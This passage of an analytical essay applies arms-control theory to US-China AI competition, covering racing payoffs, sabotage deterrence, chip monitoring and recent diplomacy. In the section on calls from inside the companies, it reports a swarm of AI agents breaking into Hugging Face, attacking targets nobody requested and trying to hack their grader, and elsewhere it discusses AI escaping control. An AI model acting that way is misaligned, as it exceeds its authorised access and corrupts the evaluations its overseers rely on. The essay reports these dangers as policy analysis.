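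Reacting too readily also makes an agreement less valuable. If each round carried a 5% chance of a false alarm that ended the agreement for good, keeping it would be worth about 24 instead of 30.

### When one successful cheat is enough

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out. Suppose cheating leads to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The cheat then receives T in every later round, because no rival can punish it. With the same numbers, cheating is worth 50 and restraint 30. More patience doesn't make restraint the better choice, because T is larger than R in every round.

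What matters now is q, the chance that the other side notices the project and stops it before it succeeds. For simplicity, suppose that a cheat who fails gets P in every round and one who succeeds gets T. Cheating is then worth qP + (1 − q)T per round, and it doesn't pay if

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the same fraction as before, but it is now the minimum chance of stopping the cheat in time, whatever the value of δ. If T is 5, a 50% chance is enough. If dominance is worth 20 a round, the chance has to be at least 17/19, or 89%, and if it is worth 100, the chance has to be 98%. The potential victim may want a higher chance still, since it would have no later rounds in which to recover.

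A catastrophe can also remove the threat of punishment. If a secret project releases a pathogen that kills most people, there may be nobody left to punish the cheat, and punishment would not undo the harm. A government that foresaw this would hold back for its own sake, so the danger comes mainly from governments that underestimate the risk. Threatening to restart one's own programme is also a poor deterrent, because doing so would create a second dangerous project. An agreement would have to block the dangerous step in advance, perhaps by controlling the materials it requires, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have done with uranium.

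### What inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms agreements is the closer inspection that would help detect violations sooner. An inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base, or that the troops there have no ammunition.

In one model, a state could arm and its rival wants to be sure that it doesn't. The state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or admit inspectors. Suppose cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60%. If inspectors could raise that chance to 75% before they learned enough to tempt the rival to attack, any level of inspection that put the chance between 60% and 75% would support a deal. If they learned that much by the time the chance reached 40%, no level of inspection would support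 a deal, even though both states would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed all cheating and nothing else, even if cheating could produce a decisive new weapon and the victim could respond only slowly. The victim would see the project begin and respond just as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. The prospect of a decisive advantage therefore rules out an agreement only if the project can go undetected. But this result assumes that a state makes only modest progress in any one round of the model, so it doesn't cover sudden breakthroughs.

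Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

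Coe and Vaynman think that fully open inspections would have prevented the war if they had posed no danger to Saddam. That is less certain than they suggest, because a government already trying to overthrow him may have wanted more than disarmament.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could keep track of it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. It feared that inspectors would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Whether a weapon was offensive or defensive seems to have mattered less. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the records that this decided which arms governments limited, and each country tended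 to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missile forces and inspecting them extensively. The Soviet Union refused. A freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States, and it also had reason to object to the inspections. American officials privately concluded they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their production plants either. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the SALT I agreement limited those instead of the missiles themselves, and neither country had to admit inspectors.

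The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Its own officials later called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. The hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could check the size of the second stage through the closed canister.

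Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how disorganised the Soviet divisions there were and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him because they had decided that this would embarrass the army but not weaken it.

The INF case is good evidence that clever engineering can make inspections safer. But it also shows how hard the theory is to test, because the Soviet leadership's opinion of the risk also changed between the failed talks of 1983 and the treaty of 1987, and that opinion may have depended on how hostile the United States seemed. Gray could fairly reply that the politics had improved first. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.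 The cases are therefore important, but we don't know how much of that spending safer inspections could have prevented.

### Telling weapons from ordinary goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 military technologies, nearly all with some civilian use, to see which ones make this problem worst. In their theory, the problem depends on how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and they will see many other secrets while they look if the technology is widely used.

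| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | States can agree if they restrict inspections or rely on spies. Example: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can often accept them. Example: nuclear fuel | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Examples: cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |

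Nuclear plants can be used to produce either power or bombs, as Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants warned, but inspecting a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or airfields. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

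Satellites became much harder to limit through arms agreements during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help might reveal too much about other American satellites.

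Technologies can also become easier to control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and nuclear missiles. Later, it put the missiles in silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation helped make SALT I possible, apart from any improvement in satellites. Satellites improved within a few years of the separation, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

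The evidence for the dead zone is thin. It contains only five technologies, and one of them is motor vehicles, which few governments would have wanted to give up anyway. The only agreement within it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors, which fits the theory. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong there too. For such technologies, they suggest rules about what states do instead of what they own, because other states can detect an attack on a satellite more easily than the ability to carry one out. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done, which might be tolerable if a satellite is broken but not if someone releases a germ that nobody can contain.

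### How low can arms go?

Even states that can count each other's weapons perfectly may be unable to give them all up, because one side could break out, meaning leave or cheat on the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) shows that rivals can agree to hold fewer arms, but not so few that breakout followed by war becomes attractive. Coe and Vaynman note that in Fearon's model, each side can build a certain amount before the other reacts.

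A simplified version shows why there is a minimum. Two states each own n tanks, and either could build 60 more before the other responded. Together they hold territory worth 100, split equally. War costs each side 30, and a state's chance of winning everything equals its share of all the tanks. A state that breaks out and attacks can therefore expect

100(n + 60)/(2n + 60) − 30

compared with 50 if it keeps the peace.

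| Tanks on each side before breakout | Attacker's chance of winning | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 27 |
| 50 | 69% | 39 |
| 20 | 80% | 50 |
| 10 | 88% | 58 |
| 0 | 100% | 70 |

If each side has fewer than 20 tanks, a state can gain by breaking the agreement, building more tanks and attacking, so 20 is the minimum safe level. If quicker detection cut the number of tanks a state could add before being caught from 60 to 30, the minimum would fall to 10. If the cost of war were 10 instead of 30, the minimum would rise to 120, so states that expect to win at low cost can't safely disarm very far. The threat of a future arms race can't remove the minimum, because a defeated state could not take part in one.

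If Waltz was right that a small, protected force is enough to deter, tanks are a poor guide to nuclear weapons at most arsenal sizes. But cheating could still bring a large advantage under a total ban, where a state that rebuilt even a few warheads would have the only ones in the world. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more. Technologies so dangerous that even one working example is too many have to be banned rather than limited, and the ban has to make rebuilding slow as well as forbid it.

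### Judging a proposed agreement

Anyone assessing a new proposal could start by asking:

- Would each side prefer mutual restraint if it could be sure of the other?
- Would the victim of cheating notice and respond before the cheating had paid off?
- Can inspectors tell what the agreement forbids from what it allows?
- Can they do so without learning secrets that would help in an attack?
- After a breakout, could the victim still defend itself?

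The INF Treaty lasted for three decades because both sides wanted the missiles gone, could check on them without exposing much else, and kept thousands of other warheads in case the other side cheated. Both sides also saw the danger of an arms race in orbit, but the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed because neither could tell a weapon from a repair craft without inspections that the other considered too revealing.

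## How well does the arms-control analogy fit AI?

Even at the hardest site to monitor under the INF Treaty, inspectors could scan a canister at the factory gate to tell whether the missile inside was banned. No comparable scanner exists for AI, because a data centre training a dangerous new system looks much like one answering customers' questions, and the same chips may do both in one week. People who want limits on AI still look to nuclear arms control because it is the longest record of hostile great powers limiting something that could destroy them.

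### AI compared with the bomb

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Reactors have one, warheads don't | The same system can design a drug or plan a cyberattack | Harder |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mixed |
| Copying | Needs rare material and large plants | A thief can copy a finished system as a file | Mixed |
| Speed of change | Years between new weapons | Months or weeks between new systems | Harder |
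| Counting | Missiles and warheads are separate objects | Chips are countable, but abilities are hard to measure | Harder |
| Danger to the developer | Accidents and retaliation | Also losing control of the system itself | Easier, if governments believe in it |

AI is harder to restrict than missiles because it also has civilian uses. Washington and Moscow could scrap 2,692 missiles without making anyone's daily life worse, but a halt to more capable AI would also delay new medicines and cheaper software. Civilian use also puts AI in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors have to look closely to check compliance and can hardly avoid seeing other secrets.

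Private ownership of AI has both drawbacks and advantages for arms control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compares this with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. But a government can use courts and regulators against its own companies, which it can't do against a foreign state. AI researchers also change jobs, publish their work and sign public statements about their worries, which staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, could hardly have done.

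A spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas a trained AI system is a very large file of numbers that anyone who steals it can run with enough chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state. Rivals can also pay to use a better system and train their own on its answers. A single leak could therefore undo a ban. But theft and copying also make a lead harder to keep, so a state has less to gain by racing for one.

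A treaty that limits a specific kind of technology can become outdated while it is being negotiated. During the SALT I talks, which lasted about two and a half years, the United States began fitting missiles with several warheads each. AI changes much faster than missiles did, so negotiators could easily agree to limit a kind of system that developers no longer build.

The danger of losing control of AI is the difference that most favours cooperation. A state gains nothing when its rival's AI escapes, so it has a selfish reason to help the rival prevent that. The United States set a nuclear precedent when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a warhead. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every more ambitious plan fails. That seems right, but in Stafford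 and colleagues' model, a modest safety improvement can lead states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for a state that races to superintelligence: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the winning AI. The first two are familiar from older arms races.

At most one state can come first, and it may not be the one that started the race. Coming first may also be worth less than racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps no state could dominate a rival only one level behind. Theft would keep the gap small, and a state would need time to build the factories and robots that turn a more capable system into military power.

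The obvious objection is that AI could soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a huge one, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. This is a good reason to fear the race, but it doesn't show that a leader who did keep control wouldn't dominate. The objection has also grown stronger since they wrote. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

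AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government might also fear that a rival's AI was about to find its submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving it unable to retaliate. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence, but a frightened government might still fire first.

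Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, the attack might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Leaders might risk an attack anyway if they could see an intelligence explosion beginning in the rival country. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gives the two countries another thing to fight over.

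Racing increases the third danger because safety research takes time. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a race doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a better one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer will release it regardless. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

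### Do the payoffs favour racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the game as they think supporters of a race see it, then change one payoff at a time.

| Step in the argument | T (race alone) | R (neither races) | P (both race) | S (left behind) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
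| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first change does not affect the choice, since a state would still do better to race whatever its rival did. The second helps only a little. With T and R equal, a state would gain nothing by racing if its rival held back, but it would still be better off racing if it had misjudged its rival, so a cautious government would race.

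So the argument depends on the last row, where R rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would reduce the dangers. That is a fair estimate of what a working agreement would be worth. But the states benefit only if they can make the agreement work, and supporters of a race dispute that this is possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but not to work out how much trust a government needs. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then in the last row holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. If being left behind is worth −5 instead of 0, the order of the payoffs is the same, but q has to be above three quarters. A government that is terrified of being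 left behind would therefore need to be fairly sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no state is ever in that situation, partly because its own behaviour affects its rival's. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and may then take the rival's response as proof that it was right.

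### Is a race already under way?

American officials often talk as if it is. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The Trump administration's AI plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 the president declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

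Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to human-level AI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many strong models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues made a similar case in October 2026. They found little of the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes, and little public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

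Even so, American policy in the autumn of 2026 had some features of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one that avoids slowing itself down and tries to slow its rivals. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

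The evidence about China is harder to interpret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still allowed it to buy. A country racing towards superintelligence would presumably want every chip it could get, but Bessent explained the few orders by saying China was trying to build a chip industry that didn't depend on America. A five-year plan that promotes technology in general is also weak evidence of a race to one particular system. But the lack of public evidence can't rule out a secret project, since Western governments learned little about Biopreparat until a director defected.

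Much of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Private companies are clearly racing in the ordinary sense, since they hurry to stay ahead of each other, and many of their employees say this worries them. The American government wants its companies to win. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government has made superintelligence its goal. This matters because a state that races against an opponent who isn't racing may provoke the contest it feared.

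### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a race without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence. A government could begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The threat is meant to deter every government from starting such a project.

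MAIM has one large advantage over a treaty, which is that it doesn't require either side to trust the other. But nuclear deterrence has to prevent an attack, which everyone would notice. MAIM has to prevent research, which is gradual and easier to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several weak points:

- Sabotage may stop working. A well-funded project could use AI to find and repair its own security flaws. If only missiles could stop it, the other side would have to choose between giving up and risking a nuclear war.
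- A government could strike by mistake. If it wrongly believed that a certain data centre was training a forbidden system, it might attack a nuclear-armed country over nothing.
- The threat only works on people who believe it. Both governments have to think that advanced AI is dangerous or decisive enough for the other to fight over.
- It can't last. Better chips and better methods would eventually let developers do without the giant data centres that make good targets.
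- It may produce worse AI. States would want systems that were good at fighting their rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

A state that cheated successfully could gain a decisive advantage, so the threat of sabotage would deter cheating only if sabotage were very reliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have seldom used them to do severe, targeted damage.

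They still don't reject the idea, because a race might lead to nuclear war too, and they can't tell whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous. Deterrence could at least buy time for safety research and negotiation. It makes more sense as an emergency measure than as a permanent arrangement, especially since the attacks could destroy the trust negotiators would need.

### A monopoly, an agency or a moratorium

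Other proposals would need the rivals' consent. The most ambitious would concentrate advanced AI research in a single international project, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans would have done with atomic energy. Its managers would have no competitor to beat, so they could take as long as they needed to work on safety.

The United States and China would first have to agree on who ran the joint project. The atomic plans failed partly over who should go first, and the same dispute would arise here, because the United States would have to share its lead and China would have to trust a project that grew largely out of American companies. The project would also be a monopoly, with no rival to check it. If superintelligence gives its owner power over everyone else, whoever controlled the project would have that power, even if the project were nominally international. The Acheson-Lilienthal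 authority could have left the safer uses of atomic energy to others, but it is less clear which parts of AI research would be safe to leave outside the project.

An international agency that set rules and inspected companies would ask for less. Companies could keep developing AI but would have to test each system for dangerous abilities before going further. As with the bakeries' hygiene rule, a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one. But the agency would have to judge whether systems were safe, and experts disagree about how to test for that. It would also need access to the leading companies, because otherwise it would know only what they chose to tell it.

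Under a moratorium, states would agree not to build systems beyond some limit until researchers knew how to control them. This would deal most directly with the danger of losing control, because the dangerous systems would not be built. States would also gain the most from cheating under this plan, because everyone else would have stopped at the limit. Negotiators would have to define a limit they could verify and agree on what evidence would be enough to lift it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any such ban could last, because better methods would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

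### Watching chips and data centres

Nearly all these plans rely on some substitute for counting missiles, and the best candidate is computing power. The most advanced AI systems require huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An agreement could treat the chips roughly as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan treated uranium.

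Monitoring would probably combine several methods. Governments could register chips as they left the factory, and inspectors could check occasionally that the chips were where their owners said they were. Satellites could be used to look for large undeclared data centres. Inside declared ones, sealed devices could record how much computing each job used, which would let inspectors look for forbidden training without reading the data. Employees could report what the records missed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor agreements, although each side would want to be sure who controlled it.

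Counting chips has a weakness that counting missiles doesn't, because the same chips can do more each year as programmers find better methods. A missile that carries one warhead won't carry ten unless somebody rebuilds it. Suppose a country has two million chips, and a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips now, or 5% of the total. If the number needed halves every year, the system will take less than 0.2% of those chips in five years.

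| Years after signing | Chips needed for the forbidden system | Share of the country's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 6,250 | 0.3% |
| 6 | about 1,560 | 0.08% |

In an invented example, inspectors in the first year could lose track of one chip in fifty and still be confident that nobody had hidden enough to build the forbidden system. Six years later, losing track of one in a thousand would be too many. After ten years, fewer than 100 chips would be enough to build the system. The number of chips needed could fall faster or slower than this, but any steady fall would have the same effect. Chip monitoring could therefore support an agreement for some years, and the parties would have to use that time to find something better.

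Monitoring also faces the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in other arms talks. An inspector inside a data centre might learn how to steal the system a company is training there, or what the army uses it for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a central research problem in how to confirm that a developer is keeping the rules while revealing as little else as possible. They find even fewer concrete ideas for enforcement than for monitoring. Economic sanctions are the usual tool, but they might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world within a year.

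### Calls from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. They warned that AI research might soon become largely automated and speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

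The employees who signed the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Building the tools first makes sense if that takes years. Leaving out an immediate slowdown also made the statement easier to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees would accept a limit on their own company's work.

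Amodei went further in September. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Besides the recent acceleration, he was worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps:

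1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports such commitments because they let rivals see early whether a company is holding back. The second step would need government support, since an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel.

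In describing the third step, Amodei says that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. This appeals to American readers, but it gives China a reason to refuse. The state that is behind has the most reason to gamble, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A Chinese government that believed Amodei would want to know what it would get in return.

### What the United States and China agreed

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, and American officials had described a little more.

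| | Who has confirmed it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | Whether the November round took place |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents count, and whether the channel works yet |
| Exchanges on how to test advanced systems | Bessent said he expected them | Whether China has agreed |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | The exact wording, and how anyone would check |
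| Any limit on building AI | Nobody | |

China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement during September's trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence.

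An incident channel could be useful if an American company's AI escaped and began attacking Chinese computers. A quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But the caller would have to admit that it had lost control of its technology, and might reveal how capable that technology was. For somewhat similar reasons, governments have never used their right to request challenge inspections of chemical sites. An October article by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, listed what the two sides still had to settle, including which incidents to report, how soon to report them, and what would happen to a side that failed to report.

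Lonergan points out that neither measure restrains anyone's work on AI or includes any means of verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Schelling and Halperin would have counted them as arms control, since their definition included hotlines, but the two governments have given up little under either label. China has also said that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

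The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. On November 24, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the round as due. It is unclear whether it took place by the end of the month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That version would not cover the many smaller decisions for which armies already use AI, such as suggesting targets. The two countries had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so even the narrow version would extend that promise to conventional war. But this is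 Bessent's account of a conversation, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a human officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, and that this had "nothing to do" with the agreement on military AI. Trump and Xi also left their dispute over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

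## What are the strongest arguments against seeking cooperation?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit what they build. Many people think the two countries are right to stop there, and some of their reasons apply to germs and bombs too. Others would welcome restraint but distrust the companies or governments that would be in charge of it.

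### Restraint could reward whoever cheats

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case against relying on treaties. He expected an intelligence explosion that would turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. Any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it can also see what it would gain by building it first. Rivals with a reason to negotiate a treaty therefore also have a reason to cheat on it, and each knows this about the other. Aschenbrenner thought any agreement would be very unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and the potential gain so great.

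Concealment is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A superpower that hid 100 extra warheads in 1985 would have gained almost nothing, because its rival had more than 20,000.

Dropping out of a race can also raise the risk of disaster if the developer who quits is the more careful one. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first. One would run a 10% risk of disaster and the other 30%, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful one quits, the developer with fewer scruples is certain to win, and the risk rises to 30%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument against a pause in AI development. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

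But the careful developer in this example stops alone. If both stop, neither risk arises unless one cheats, and the other may notice in time to respond. For now, the chips and electricity that a forbidden AI project would need are hard to hide. Winning is also worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built. A government working in secret, in a hurry and without outside testers is badly placed to do that, although this won't deter a government that doesn't realise it.

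Countries that cheat on an agreement don't always gain a decisive advantage, either. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade without gaining one. This example is less reassuring for a technology whose first owner might dominate everyone else.

Aschenbrenner's argument does limit what a treaty should forbid. A ban on something a state could build in three months with hidden chips would restrain only honest governments, and might be worse than no ban. AI may not be that easy to build in secret yet, but it gets easier as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

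Aschenbrenner favored a deal with China once the United States was clearly winning. The United States would offer a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence. His disagreement with people who want an early treaty is largely about timing.

### A lead could buy time for caution

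A developer can stop for a year of testing without losing its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted democracies to build a large lead and use part of it for safety work if they had to.

To see how much a lead might be worth, suppose that a new system would carry a 20% risk of disaster if its developer used it immediately, and that each six months of safety work halves the risk. The developer can work on safety only until its rival catches up.

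| Lead spent on safety work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 6 weeks | 17% |
| 4 months | 13% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 2 years | 1.3% |

The shorter times are closer to the present situation. Chinese models that anyone can download trail the best American ones by about four months, according to a news report cited in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026). Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff off work that advances AI. Anthropic did this without any agreement from rivals, so a leader can give up some of its lead voluntarily. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and a leader that expects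 its rival to catch up soon may be unwilling to give up more.

Building a lead can also use up the time it was supposed to provide for safety work. If a company brings a dangerous system forward by two years and then spends two years making it safe, the world gets the system on the original date. Rushing helps only if safety researchers learn more from two years with the finished system than from two years with weaker ones. That may be true, and in his September essay Amodei compared studying the dangers of the AI of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the rival may respond by rushing too, and then both sides lose the two years. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that being ahead helps a company pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

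A rival might also try to undo the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union didn't attack but stole designs and built its own bomb as fast as it could. Most attacks on nuclear programmes have been by stronger states on weaker ones that were catching up, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. So a leading country is probably more likely to face theft and a faster race than an attack.

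But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because Stalin wasn't facing permanent defeat. America had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A government that expected to permanently lose its ability to retaliate would have a stronger motive to attack. In the example, increasing the lead from four months to two years cuts the risk of losing control from about 13% to 1.3%. If war would be as bad as losing control, the larger lead is worth seeking only if it adds less than about 11 percentage points to the chance of war.

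A careful developer has good reason to protect an existing lead, for instance by guarding its systems against theft. That doesn't require anyone to go faster, and it leaves the leader with something to offer in negotiations. The case for rushing to create a lead is much weaker, because the rival will respond and the leader may not stop when it should.

### What does delay cost?

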